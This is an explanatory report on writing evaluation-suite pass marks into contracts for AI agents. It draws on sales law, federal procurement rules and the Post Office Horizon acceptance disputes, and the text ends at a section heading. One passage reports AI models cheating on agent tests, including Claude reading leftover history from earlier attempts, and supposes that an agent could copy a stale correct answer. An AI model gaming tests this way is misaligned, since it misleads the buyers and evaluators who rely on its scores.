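# Evaluation Suites as Acceptance Criteria in Contracts for AI Agents

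## Buying an AI agent on the strength of test results

An acceptance criterion is a condition in a contract that a delivery must meet before the buyer has to accept it. For an AI agent, the buyer and vendor can agree on a minimum test score as that condition. The agent attempts an agreed set of tasks, and if it reaches the minimum score, the buyer accepts the delivery as conforming to the contract. Acceptance usually triggers payment and narrows the buyer's right to reject the product later.

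Clauses of this kind are probably still rare. Bloomberg Law's *AI's Risks Fly Under Contract Drafters' Radar* (2026) reports that AI-specific terms of any sort seldom appeared in a search of more than 670 technology agreements signed since the start of 2023. The search covered publicly filed agreements, though, and most contracts are never filed publicly. Testing methods are also at an early stage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wants evaluations to inform procurement decisions, but it acknowledges in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent ways of running them have only begun to emerge.

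In this invented example, a city receives 30,000 applications a year for residents' parking permits. Clerks read each application, check the address and the vehicle, collect the fee and enter the permit in a database. The city wants to buy an agent that does this work and passes doubtful cases to a clerk. Local governments already use AI (Chu and Rouault, 2026, *Between Hype and Reality*), and permit processing looks like a promising use for it. Public-sector tasks tend to be well documented, consistent in structure and repetitive (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026, *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*). The vendor's demonstration went smoothly, and the city now has to decide what the contract should promise.

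### What the vendor delivers

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes several steps and uses tools to complete a task with limited supervision. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) gives a similar official US description of an agent as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding" software that equips the model with tools for a range of discretionary actions. The model alone only produces text. The scaffolding sends it the permit application and the instructions, carries out any tool calls the model writes, returns the results, and repeats this until the job ends. The permit agent consists of a model, written instructions that set out the city's rules, and connections to the permit database and the payment system.

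A test score applies to that whole combination. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by the AI company Anthropic, explains that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and its scaffolding together. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), a Salesforce test of agents that handle customer records, also scores the complete system, because one model can behave differently with other tools or another way of routing requests. If the vendor quotes a high score for the underlying model, or for another product that uses it, the city learns little about the permit agent.

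The city will often not receive a copy of the agent, because it runs on the vendor's machines. The vendor may also rent the model from another company, and either company can change its part. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), model providers update the weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's output), the safety policies and the serving infrastructure without changing the address customers use to reach the model. Ordinary software components, by contrast, have version numbers, and customers choose when to adopt a new version.

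Outsiders cannot easily establish how often such changes happen. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), researchers sent hourly requests to 189 hosted model addresses for more than four months and looked for shifts in the returned probabilities. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 of the addresses, or about 15 percent, in a period much shorter than a typical service contract. An agent can also get worse without any change to its model. In spring 2026, users complained for six weeks about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the company traced the problems to three changes in the product surrounding the model, whose weights had not changed.

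### Feature lists and uptime guarantees

Software contracts have traditionally listed the product's features and promised a level of availability, such as being online 99.9 percent of the time. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker in *Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents* (2026), vendors sell most agents on these same terms, and the standard agreement typically commits the vendor only to availability.

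A feature list works fairly well for software that follows fixed rules. If an online form calculates a permit fee correctly once, it will calculate the same fee whenever it gets the same entries. It may be true that an AI agent "reads proof-of-address documents", but the buyer still wouldn't know how often it reads them correctly, or whether it would do so twice in a row. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on 15 models the same tasks five times each, with the randomness setting at zero wherever the model allowed it. Agents that could solve a task often didn't solve it in all five runs. In the Salesforce test, one system passed 480 of 555 tasks in each of two runs, but 30 tasks had a different outcome the second time.

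Uptime does not measure how an agent behaves. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) note in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* that a hosted model can look healthy on every usual reliability measure while its behaviour changes. Agents can also do harm beyond giving bad answers. In *The Artificial Intelligence Benchmark*, the law firm Shumaker describes this risk as one of "performing a bad act". A permit agent that is online all year may charge a resident twice, or issue a permit for the wrong zone and leave the resident with parking fines. Rabanser and colleagues count a New York City government chatbot that gave illegal business advice among the systems that looked capable in internal assessments before they failed in use.

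Faegre Drinker proposes two ways to close the gap. The vendor could sell finished work instead of software and answer for its quality, as an outsourcing firm would. Or the parties could add measures such as error rates and turnaround times to the usual software agreement. Both proposals assume that someone can define a correctly handled application and count the applications that meet the definition.

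### One task from an evaluation suite

An evaluation suite is a set of tasks together with the environment, grading rules and metrics used to score an agent on them. A benchmark is usually a standardised suite that many people use to compare systems. The city's suite has 200 tasks, each an imaginary application. The format below borrows from *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), whose 507 business tasks each have starting records, a user's goal, a set of tools, a simulated user and hidden checks.

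The task depends on one of the city's rules. A resident whose vehicle registration still shows an old address can get a temporary permit, which ends 60 days after the move.

| Part of the task | Content |
|---|---|
| Starting records | The date is 20 March. 14 Alder Street lies in zone C. A former tenant still holds an active permit there; the household limit is two. |
| Input | "I've just moved to 14 Alder Street and need a permit for my car." The applicant attaches a recent electricity bill and a vehicle registration with the old address. |
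| Simulated applicant | Knows the moving date, 3 March, and gives it only if the agent asks. |
| Permitted tools | Look up an address, search permits, read a registration, message the applicant, charge a fee, issue a permit, cancel a permit, refer the case to a clerk. |
| Correct final state | One new temporary permit for this car, zone C, ending 2 May. One charge of $15. The application stands as approved. All other records are as they were. |
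| Grading rule | The task counts as passed only if the final state is correct in every respect and the last message tells the applicant the end date and the need to update the registration. |

The environment is a copy of the permit system filled with made-up records. A separate program, called an evaluation harness, resets those records before each attempt, delivers the application, has a second language model play the applicant, and logs every step. The way this closed environment is set up can distort a result. NAAIMES (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI evaluators, lists environment configuration, scaffolding and reliability among the additional difficulties of testing agents.

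A grader is the program, person or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded. A program can quickly compare the permit database with the correct final state and gives the same verdict every time, but it may reject a valid answer in an unexpected form. A language model can judge whether the message to the applicant explains the end date, but its verdicts may vary, and somebody has to check them against human ones. Human graders are the standard against which the other two are measured, but they are slow and expensive. For the Alder Street task, the city would use a program to check the records and a model to grade the message. Banerjee and colleagues split the grading the same way, and in their test the model that grades replies cannot override a failed check on the records.

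The records an agent leaves matter more than its final message. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends by saying a flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A grader can easily miss the difference, as in one run of the Salesforce test where an agent processed a $15.50 checkout twice. Its reply passed, and so did the checks on which actions it took and in what order, but the customer's loyalty balance was 310 points when it should have been 155. Across the sixteen systems tested, 650 attempts passed the check on the reply but failed the task as a whole.

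It is less clear how much the grader should check the steps the agent took. The table above doesn't specify whether the agent must read the registration before it looks up the address. Li and colleagues accept any route that ends with the right records, and Anthropic warns that requiring a fixed sequence of steps penalizes good solutions the designers had not thought of. But 164 of the 555 Salesforce tasks require a certain order. A public authority may have good reasons to include a few such checks. For example, the city might want the agent to establish eligibility before taking payment.

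Writing the task also tests whether the rule is clear. Anthropic's standard for a good task is that two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict on an attempt. If one permit clerk counts the 60 days from the move and another from the application, the task has no right answer until the city settles the point, and the city could learn nothing about the agent from a failed attempt.

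The last two parts are the metric and the pass mark. The metric turns 200 separate verdicts into one score, and the pass mark is the lowest score that meets the acceptance criterion. The city measures the share of tasks the agent passes on a single attempt and sets the pass mark at 90 percent, or 180 tasks. It could have chosen a stricter metric, the share of tasks on which repeated attempts all succeed. *τ-bench* (2024), an earlier test of customer-service agents, introduced that metric to measure consistency. The choice can decide whether an agent passes, so a percentage in a contract is ambiguous unless the contract also names the metric. In Li and colleagues' test, an agent running on Claude Opus 5 scored 66.5 percent by the first metric and 47.5 percent when all 20 attempts at a task had to succeed.

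### Four uses of a test result

The city could run these 200 tasks at several points in the purchase, and the same number would answer a different question each time.

Before signing a contract, the city may test several bidders' products to choose among them. Only the ranking matters at this stage, so the city can still choose the right vendor with a suite so hard that the best bidder scores 60 percent. A 2025 White House memorandum, M-25-22, requires US federal agencies to include terms on pre-award testing in solicitations and contracts, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*.

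Acceptance comes after the contract is signed and concerns one delivery. The city has already chosen a vendor and must now decide whether this agent, set up with the city's rules and connected to its systems, is what the vendor agreed to supply. That decision requires an absolute standard, fixed in advance, and the result has a legal consequence.

Monitoring continues for the life of the contract. Under the memorandum, agencies should also secure the right to evaluate AI systems regularly. JD Supra connects this with the quality assurance surveillance plan, in which a US agency states how it will measure a contractor's performance. Much of the material monitored is live applications, which have no answer key unless a clerk decides the case again.

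In certification, a regulator checks whether a product meets a public standard, regardless of who buys it. Aviation works like this, and Rabanser and colleagues use it as their model when they suggest that organisations set minimum thresholds for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial to real work. The comparison is useful, but each organisation would set its own thresholds, which makes them closer to acceptance criteria. A certificate might assure the city that an agent is generally dependable, but it would not cover the 60-day rule.

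From here on, this report covers the use of test results for acceptance. It discusses the other uses only where a buyer relies on one result for two purposes, for instance by treating the score that won the bid as proof that the delivered agent conforms to the contract.

### Who can influence the result

Several parties can influence the score. The vendor builds the agent, chooses which version to submit, and can adjust it to any test it has seen. The buyer supplies the rules and sample records, and may want the agent to fail if the budget has shrunk, or to pass if the launch date has already been announced. An outside tester may run the suite for them, but it still depends on others for funding and information. NIST reports that its AI centre, for example, has an agreement to support evaluation during procurement with the General Services Administration, the US government's central purchasing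 agency.

The fourth party is the agent, and buying a truck or a payroll program involves no such party. NIST's *CAISI Research Blog* points to the centre's write-up on how AI models can cheat on tests of agents. Anthropic saw a mild case in its own work, when Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by reading the history that earlier attempts had left in the environment. If the city's contractor forgot to clear the permit database between attempts, the agent might find the Alder Street permit already there with the correct end date and copy it, even if nobody at the vendor intended that.

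Here, gaming means any act by the vendor, agent, buyer or tester that makes a result misleading in that party's favour. Every such purchase raises the questions of who should write the tests and who can game them, and the answers conflict. The vendor knows best where its agent fails, but also has the strongest reason to leave those cases out. The city's clerks know which applications go wrong and how a mistake affects a resident, but they may never have written a software test. The vendor can also prepare for the tests using whatever the clerks show it to agree on the terms.

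## What acceptance means in contract law and software testing

A buyer usually accepts a delivery by declaring that it meets the contract, but the law can also treat silence or use as acceptance. Software buyers often say "acceptance" when they mean delivery, payment or launch, which can happen weeks apart.

Suppose the vendor delivers the permit agent on 1 June by connecting it to the city's systems. The city can now inspect the agent but has not yet accepted it. The agent passes 184 of the 200 tasks, and on 15 June an official signs a certificate of acceptance. The city pays the invoice on 30 June. If the contract had required a deposit in May, paying it would not have counted as acceptance, because under US sales law a buyer who must pay before inspection keeps the right to inspect. On 8 July, after the clerks have finished their training, the licensing manager approves the agent to go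 live and decide real applications. The city could withhold this approval even after accepting and paying for the agent. The vendor's warranty, a promise about quality that survives acceptance, runs until the following June. If a covered fault appears in October, the city can claim damages, but it has to prove the fault and normally keeps the agent.

### Inspection, rejection and revocation in US sales law

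Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every US state except Louisiana has enacted, governs sales of goods. Under section 2-513, the buyer may inspect the goods before paying or accepting, at any reasonable time and place and in any reasonable manner. The buyer pays for the inspection but can recover the cost if the goods do not conform and the buyer rejects them.

The parties can agree otherwise. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a law school that nearly licensed a generative AI platform on terms forbidding any "test or review" of it, but had the restriction removed in last-minute negotiations. An agreed test can also narrow the right to inspect. When a contract fixes a method of inspection, that method is presumed exclusive under the code. If the city names the 200 tasks as the inspection without reserving other methods, it may lose the right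 to reject the agent over a problem a clerk notices while trying it out separately.

Section 2-601 lets a buyer reject goods that fail "in any respect" to conform to the contract, which lawyers call the perfect tender rule. On its face, the city could reject an agent that passed 179 tasks when the contract required 180. The rule is less strict in practice, because the seller often gets a chance to repair the defect and deliver again, and the buyer must give notice of rejection within a reasonable time.

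*What constitutes acceptance of goods* (Illinois General Assembly, 1961), the Illinois version of Section 2-606, lists three ways a buyer can accept goods. After a reasonable opportunity to inspect, the buyer can tell the seller that the goods conform or that it will keep them anyway. It can also accept by failing to reject them effectively, or by doing something inconsistent with the seller's ownership. A city that is slow to run its tests could therefore accept the agent by doing nothing.

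Using the agent could also count as acceptance. If the city let it decide live applications during a pilot, the vendor could argue that the city had begun to treat the agent as its own. Buyers have some protection while they are trying a product out. OregonLaws' *What constitutes acceptance of goods* lists *Can-Key Industries v. Industrial Leasing Corp.* (1979), in which using equipment for an initial inspection, and then while trying to fix it, did not amount to acceptance. A buyer that accepts part of a commercial unit accepts all of it, so the city probably could not keep the agent's document reader and return its payment functions.

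Once a buyer accepts, it can no longer reject the goods, and it bears the burden of proving any defect. Section 2-608 still lets the buyer revoke its acceptance, but on narrower grounds. Suppose the city discovers in September that the agent charges residents twice when they resubmit a form. To revoke, the city would have to show that the defect substantially impairs the agent's value to it, and either that the defect was hard to discover before acceptance or that the vendor's assurances led it to accept. A buyer that knew of such a defect when it accepted can also revoke if it reasonably expected a repair that never came. In either case, the buyer must revoke within a reasonable time and before the goods change substantially for reasons other than their own defects.

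An agreed evaluation suite could weaken the city's case for revoking acceptance. The vendor would point out that the city had approved the payment tasks and could have added one with a resubmitted form. The city would reply that no set of 200 tasks covers every sequence of clicks residents might make. It is unclear which argument would win.

### Why software fits these rules badly

Article 2 applies to goods, which it defines as movable things. A program on a disk fits that definition well enough, and in *Advent Systems v. Unisys* (1991) a US federal appeals court treated software as goods. But a licence to use a program is not quite a sale, and custom programming and staff training look more like services. When a contract mixes goods and services, many courts ask which predominates.

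The objection is stronger for a hosted agent because the city never receives a copy. It sends applications to the vendor's computers and receives decisions, and courts have often treated such arrangements as services. Lease law does not solve the problem, because the similar acceptance rule for rented property in the N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code's *Acceptance of Goods* (2014) also covers only goods.

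If Article 2 does not apply, judge-made contract law does, and it has no perfect tender rule. A party that has substantially performed can usually collect the price, less damages for the shortfall. A vendor whose agent passed 179 tasks instead of 180 would have a good claim to be paid. Courts enforce an express condition more strictly, so the contract should state that no payment is due until the agent reaches the pass mark. The city should also specify how long it has to test, how it rejects the agent, and whether its silence counts as acceptance, because it could not rely on the default rules that Article 2 provides for much of this in sales of goods.

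English law reaches similar results with harsher rules. Under the Sale of Goods Act 1979, a buyer gets a reasonable opportunity to examine the goods and can accept them by saying so, by acting inconsistently with the seller's ownership or by keeping them too long. A business buyer cannot reject goods for a breach so slight that rejection would be unreasonable, which might protect the vendor with 179 passes. After acceptance, the buyer has no general equivalent of revocation and can usually claim only damages. English judges have also struggled to decide whether software counts as goods. In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), a dispute over a council's faulty tax program, one appeal judge thought that a disk was goods but the program on it was not.

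### Acceptance in US federal purchasing

The Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs most purchases by US federal agencies, avoids part of this difficulty because its acceptance rules cover services as well as supplies. The regulation has been undergoing an overhaul since 2025, and agencies have adopted replacement text part by part. The numbers below predate the overhaul, so anyone drafting a contract should check them against the text in force at the time.

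Under Part 46, acceptance is an authorised official's acknowledgment that supplies or services meet the contract's quality and quantity requirements. It can come before, at or after delivery, but ordinarily not until the government has finished its own quality checks. The standard inspection clause for fixed-price supplies makes acceptance conclusive except in cases of fraud, gross mistakes amounting to fraud, or latent defects, which are faults that a reasonable inspection would not have revealed. The parties can add other exceptions.

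An agency buying a ready-made AI agent would more likely use clause 52.212-4, the standard terms for commercial products and services. The vendor may offer only conforming items for acceptance, and the government may test whatever the vendor offers. If an item falls short, the government can require repair, replacement or repeated work at no extra cost. If that fails, it can seek a lower price. The government keeps these rights after acceptance, but it must use them within a reasonable time after it found or should have found the defect, and before the item's condition changes substantially. These limits closely follow the commercial code's limits on revoking acceptance.

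Subpart 9.3 covers first article testing. An agency ordering 5,000 radios, for example, can require the manufacturer to submit an early unit and wait for approval before producing the rest. A manufacturer that buys materials or starts production before approval normally does so at its own risk. Testing makes sense when, for example, the supplier is new to the government or a known supplier has changed its manufacturing process. It does not normally apply to products ordinarily sold on the commercial market, so it would not cover most off-the-shelf agents. Approval of a first article is also weak evidence about later units unless they are made the same way.

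Ho and colleagues argue that performance measurement and procurement law already give the US government much of the authority it needs to evaluate AI, although recent AI-specific memoranda have added new duties.

### Types of acceptance test and grades of fault

Software teams divide acceptance testing by who has to be satisfied. A factory acceptance test takes place on the vendor's premises before installation. The vendor usually writes the procedure, and the buyer approves it and sends someone to watch. In user acceptance testing, the people who will use the software try it on realistic cases, which they or their managers should write. Operational acceptance testing covers matters such as backups, security and recovery from failures, and the buyer's technical staff usually set it. Contractual acceptance testing compares the product with the criteria in the contract, so both sides negotiate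 its content.

The city's 200 tasks would be a contractual acceptance test, although permit clerks would supply most of the material, as they would for a user acceptance test. The suite does not replace an operational test, because it does not test, for instance, what happens to 40 half-finished applications when the payment system goes down.

Ordinary software contracts grade each fault by severity and cap the number in each grade. They rarely use a single percentage as the pass mark. One UK government contract, published as Contracts Finder's *Testing Procedures*, has five severity levels. Faults at levels 1 and 2 are "material", and each test plan sets a maximum number for levels 3, 4 and 5. When a delivery meets its criteria, the buyer issues a test certificate. Contracts Finder's *Model Agreement for Services Schedules*, a template, distinguishes material from lesser faults in the same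 way.

This approach accounts for the severity of faults, which the city's 90 percent pass mark ignores. An agent can fail 20 tasks and still pass, whether it forgot to mention an end date in 20 messages or charged 20 residents twice. The city could combine the two methods by requiring 180 passes and no double charges. But someone then has to decide how to grade each fault, and that decision can become the main subject of negotiation.

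### The acceptance of Horizon

The UK Post Office installed an accounting and sales system called Horizon in its branches. The system is unusually well documented because a public inquiry published the contracts, minutes and fault reports. The buyer was Post Office Counters Ltd (POCL), which ran the branch network. The vendor was ICL Pathway, a subsidiary of the computer company ICL.

POCL's *Schedule A11* contained the acceptance criteria. The tests had to succeed, an observation period and a three-week review had to end, the faults had to stay within limits, and the parties had to agree on a timetable for repairing every remaining medium fault. A fault was high if the system failed a criterion "essential" to the service, medium if the criterion was highly desirable, and low if it was merely desirable. The system failed if it had a single high fault, more than 20 medium faults in total,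 or more than ten medium faults under any one test specification.

Pathway classified the faults first. Disputes went to a named expert, Peter Copping of PA Consulting, whose decision was binding unless POCL vetoed it, which it could do if, among other things, the issue materially compromised the integrity of the Post Office's accounting systems. After a first failure, Pathway had three months to make repairs, normally at its own expense, and would then submit the whole release again. After a second failure, POCL could terminate the contract. Even after acceptance, the national rollout needed a separate decision by a Release Authorisation Board.

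The vendor, ICL Pathway, seems to have drafted at least some of the tests. Its copyright notice appears on *DSS/POCL Implementation Part A* (1998), the specification for testing user training. No trial could begin, however, until POCL had approved its specification. In the Horizon Project's *Acceptance Review Comment Sheet*, POCL asked to see part of the system's design, not just test results, as evidence that one function worked. Pathway offered test scripts but maintained that POCL had no right to the end-to-end design, which Pathway had shown to named individuals under a confidentiality agreement.

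A live trial in about 300 branches exposed the faults that mattered most. Incident 376 concerned the weekly cash account, a branch's summary of its business. POCL received both the summary and the individual transactions behind it, and the two did not always match. According to POCL's *Report on Acceptance Incident Number 376* (1999), a branch computer sometimes recorded a transaction without its start time or type. A central program then discarded the incomplete record, but the transaction stayed in the branch's summary. POCL counted 89 differences in 20 branches in one week and 2,451 in 67 branches the next. Pathway's own controls had not caught these differences. POCL found them through special checks that it could not keep up across the full network.

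Pathway and POCL disagreed about what this meant. Pathway argued that the summaries were right and only the reporting of transactions was wrong, according to incident papers that a POCL manager faxed to POCL's lawyers (Baines, 1999). Pathway acknowledged that transactions had once been left out of a summary, but attributed this to a change in reference data rather than a fault in its system. POCL doubted the summaries themselves, and warned in its incident form that a subpostmaster, the person running a branch, might have to answer for an error the system had produced.

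By 18 August 1999 the positions were as follows, according to Acceptance Board minutes from the Horizon Programme (1999).

| Incident | Fault | POCL's rating | Pathway's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 376 | Cash accounts did not match transactions | High | Medium |
| 298 | Counter computers froze and needed restarting | High | Medium |
| 218 | Training left some managers unable to complete their accounts | High | Medium |
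| 369 | Scanners rejected pension and allowance books | Medium | Not an acceptance incident |

These ratings were not stable. Notes of a POCL meeting, in POCL (1999), appear to show that both sides rated 376 as high on 11 August and that Pathway expected a repair to lower it to medium. The list that Baines faxed two days later gives Pathway's rating as low. Pathway had also labelled some incidents "None", so it was unclear whether Pathway was denying that a fault existed or that it mattered. In meeting notes published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), Pathway agreed either to propose closing those incidents or to give them a severity.

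Sometimes a fault's rating openly depended on negotiation. In Incident 391, which concerned physical security at two sites, Pathway told the board that it would accept a medium rating if POCL agreed to its repair plan, but considered the fault low until then. The security of the sites was the same either way, but under the contract a medium fault without an agreed repair timetable blocked acceptance, and a low fault did not.

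The parties also lacked shared data. To measure the freezes in incident 298, POCL counted 126 helpdesk calls in one week from 323 branches. Telephone surveys suggested that the true number could be 50 percent higher. POCL wanted Pathway's system records, but Pathway answered that event logs alone would not be meaningful.

POCL's representatives told the board that acceptance had failed. In their *Supplemental Agreement for Change Control Note* (1999), signed on 20 August, Post Office Counters and ICL Pathway agreed that it had not been achieved. There were 15 outstanding faults, well below the cap of 20 medium faults, so meeting the fault limits depended entirely on whether faults 376, 298 and 218 were high. The agreement also made the second attempt easier. Pathway had to resubmit only the elements related to outstanding faults, rather than the whole release, and new medium faults would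 not count towards the cap. A new high fault would still prevent acceptance.

In workshops through September, the parties moved from arguing about severity to negotiating numerical criteria. The Horizon Programme's *Acceptance Workshop (7)* (1999), dated 17 September, records that Pathway had earlier proposed an error rate of no more than 1.5 percent over four weeks for incident 376. The actual average was 1.2 percent, so the system would have met this target without improving. POCL asked for 0.6 percent, and Pathway agreed on the condition that it was averaged over six weeks. For the freezes, Pathway wanted to count restarts, while POCL wanted to weight each interruption by its length and its effect on the business. They could not agree and referred the matter to senior managers.

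A week later Post Office Counters and ICL Pathway signed *The Second Supplemental Agreement* (1999), in which they agreed that acceptance "shall be deemed to have been achieved" that day. Thirteen incidents were still outstanding, including all four in the table. The agreement does not give incident 376 a final severity. Earlier that month POCL had insisted that its severity should stay high until a permanent check on the data was in place, and the new check was not due to be fully working until January 2000. Under the original criteria, one high-severity fault would have failed the system.

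In return, Pathway would repair the faults, but it only had to use "reasonable endeavours", even where a repair plan appeared to promise more. POCL could postpone the next stage of the rollout, due in January, if more than 0.6 percent of cash accounts contained discrepancies between early October and mid-November. Pathway would pay £228,000, plus £229 for each discrepancy, for POCL to continue its weekly comparison, and would compensate POCL for certain losses until the new check was working. But the rollout was already going ahead, and large payments depended on it. Pathway's first progress payment would drop from £90 million to £80 million if the system had reached at least 1,600 but fewer than 1,800 branches by 13 November.

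The agreed error rate of 0.6 percent would mean about 111 faulty accounts a week, because the companies planned to install Horizon in 18,527 branches, each producing an account every week. A document read out in the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Transcript (28/06/2024)* (2024) shows that Pathway reported a rate of 0.06 percent in January 2000, which would be about 11 accounts a week across the full network. The inquiry's technical expert, Charles Cipione, nevertheless described accounting integrity as a persistent issue during the national rollout.

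Computer Weekly's *Post Office executive produced one sided report giving Horizon system a false* recounts that more than 700 subpostmasters and branch workers were prosecuted between 1999 and 2014 after being blamed for shortfalls in their accounts. The software changed over those 15 years, and the acceptance records do not show how many of the cases, if any, involved incident 376. But they show that both companies knew in August 1999 that the accounts could be wrong, and that POCL's staff had foreseen who might be held responsible. The subpostmasters had no part in setting the tolerable error rate. The city's residents would be in a similar position if officials and the vendor alone decided how many double charges were acceptable.

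### If the model changes the day after

Suppose the vendor replaces the permit agent's model on 16 June, the day after the city signs the certificate, but keeps the same instructions and database connections. It is then hard to say what the city has accepted.

The city may have accepted only the combination it tested. Sales law supports this view because a buyer accepts particular goods, and the Horizon companies likewise accepted a named release. The changed agent would then be a new delivery that the city has neither inspected nor accepted. Similarly, in first article testing, a changed manufacturing process is grounds for another test. In practice, though, a vendor that rents its model may be unable to keep the old version running, and the city might welcome a replacement that passes 190 tasks instead of 184.

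The vendor would probably argue that the city accepted a service, and that the vendor can perform it with a different model, just as a cleaning company can send a different cleaner without asking its customer to sign a new contract. The certificate of 15 June would then show only that the service had started properly. The city would have to rely on whatever the vendor had promised about later performance, which in a standard agreement is often little more than availability.

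The commercial code would not help the city much. A warranty on goods normally covers their condition at delivery. If the agent conformed on 15 June and worked badly on the 16th because the vendor had replaced the model, the city may have no claim unless the vendor promised future performance. The code also requires a buyer to revoke acceptance before the goods change substantially. That rule makes sense when the buyer has damaged the goods, but it fits poorly when the vendor has changed them. A court might refuse to let the vendor benefit from its own change, but the city would have to argue by analogy.

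Horizon shows that even a routine update can go wrong. In July 1999, Pathway sent the trial branches a set of software repairs with no new business functions. The update had passed its tests, but about 10 percent of branches did not have it by the start of business on Monday. Under POCL's schedule, POCL could look for new faults caused by repairs only when Pathway repeated an acceptance test. For later releases, Pathway promised a policy on how to avoid destabilising the system.

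The evidence better supports the narrower reading, because the 184 passes came from testing the old combination of model, instructions and tools, whatever the contract calls it. The city therefore needs to identify that combination in the contract and specify the consequences of changing it. Without such a term, the city has paid in full, bears the burden of proving any defect, and has no test results for the agent now deciding its permits.

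## What government rules and guidance say about testing purchased AI

The AI company that wanted to forbid a law school any "test or review" of its product agreed to drop the term. Ho and colleagues offer two explanations. The school may have had more bargaining power than it realised, or the company may have included the term in every licence by default. A buyer that signed without noticing the term would have given up its chance to find out how the product behaved.

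A right to test is useful only if the buyer has both permission and access. The city's contract has to let it run its 200 tasks, and the city needs a way to run them on the permit agent it will actually use. Government rules and guidance vary in how much of this they provide, and many are not binding.

### Terms that forbid testing

Such restrictions are older than generative AI. In 1983 the computer scientist David DeWitt published a comparison of database speeds in which Oracle's product did badly. Oracle responded by forbidding customers to publish benchmark results without its consent, a restriction lawyers call a DeWitt clause. Such a clause still lets a customer test the product privately, whereas the law school's licence would have banned the test itself.

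Courts have not settled how far these terms are enforceable. In 2003 a New York court stopped the software company Network Associates from using a term that barred customers from publishing reviews or test results without permission. The court objected that the wording could mislead customers about their legal position, so the decision offers little guidance on a clearly worded ban.

Ho and colleagues propose that Congress or the White House budget office declare "no testing", "no benchmarking" and "no red-teaming" terms unenforceable in government contracts for AI that affects people's rights or safety. (Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave.) They argue that a ban on testing defeats both the government's ordinary right to inspect and White House policy, which now requires AI contracts to support monitoring and independent evaluation. Federal rules already make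 some other contract terms unenforceable, including open-ended promises in software licences to cover the vendor's legal losses.

A vendor can have good reasons to limit tests. Thousands of automated requests may slow a service that other customers share, and hostile prompts may look like a real attack. A contract can deal with these problems by limiting the volume of requests and requiring advance notice, so a complete ban mainly protects the vendor from unwelcome results.

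The proposal is not law, and it would cover only public contracts. Ho and colleagues advise private buyers to refuse "no testing" terms and ask for express permission to experiment and bring in outside evaluators. The city should do the same, because a federal policy on unenforceable terms might not decide a dispute under state contract law.

### The White House budget office memoranda

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues policy memoranda that federal agencies must follow. These memoranda do not apply to cities, and they apply to a vendor only when an agency writes their requirements into a contract. Two memoranda from April 2025 contain most of the federal policy on testing purchased AI.

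M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people's rights, safety or access to services. The agency must test such a system before deployment, under conditions that reflect the real world. It must also write an impact assessment, have someone inside the agency review that assessment independently, and monitor the system once it is in use. Under the Biden administration's M-24-10, agencies had much the same duties but also had to follow the best testing practices of their field where these existed.

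Under M-25-21, the agency is responsible for testing even when it cannot see the vendor's code, model or data. The agency can send requests to the service and observe the answers, or it can give test data to the vendor and receive the results, though the vendor then learns what is in the test.

If a federal agency bought the permit agent, it would first have to decide whether the agent was high-impact. Refusing a permit has a legal effect, but the memorandum's examples concern more serious matters, such as benefits, medical care and law enforcement. An agency could reasonably conclude that an agent handling parking permits is not high-impact and that the testing rules do not apply.

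M-25-22, which covers buying, calls for a quality assurance surveillance plan with measurable outcomes, in addition to the pre-award testing terms and regular evaluation rights described earlier. It also calls for agency staff to "assume a more active role in performance monitoring." Ho and colleagues point out that, under the general purchasing rules, either the agency or the vendor may write such a plan. A vendor could therefore propose the measures the agency later uses to judge it.

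Under the memorandum, a contract also may not stop an agency from "internally disclosing" the vendor's testing procedures or test results. Ho and colleagues find the word "internally" unclear. An agency that hires an outside laboratory has to show it the vendor's earlier results, but the vendor might object that the laboratory is not part of the agency. Ho and colleagues want OMB to confirm that agencies can share this material with evaluators they have hired, subject to safeguards.

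Two other requirements in M-25-22 affect later tests. Contracts must bar vendors from using non-public agency data to train commercially available AI without the agency's consent, and vendors must give notice before they add new AI features. If the test tasks count as agency data, the first requirement limits a vendor's use of them for training after a test.

A third memorandum, M-26-04, followed in December 2025. It carries out an executive order that directs agencies to buy only language models that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The memorandum relies mainly on documents that agencies collect, such as acceptable use policies and model cards (summaries of how a developer built and tested a model). Agencies can also ask for more detail about evaluations, but they could satisfy much of the memorandum without running their own tests.

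None of the three memoranda sets a pass mark. They are easy to undo because they rest on presidential authority rather than statute. The Trump administration replaced the Biden versions within months of taking office.

Agencies may also comply without learning much. Ho and colleagues examined how the Department of Homeland Security reported on software that flags travellers and cargo as possible threats. Older rules for large technology investments required the department to measure performance but let it choose the measures. It chose measures such as uptime, the number of shipments examined and the value of drugs seized. The department reported exceeding its target on every measure, but none covered accuracy or false alarms.

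Staffing is another weakness. The General Services Administration's Office of Evaluation Sciences completed more than 120 evaluations for agencies after 2015, but Ho and colleagues report that the office no longer exists.

### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates long-term contracts that other agencies use to place orders. In 2026 it wrote a standard AI clause, 552.239-7001, for these contracts. Once the clause is in a contract, it binds the vendor directly, unlike a memorandum.

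#### The March draft

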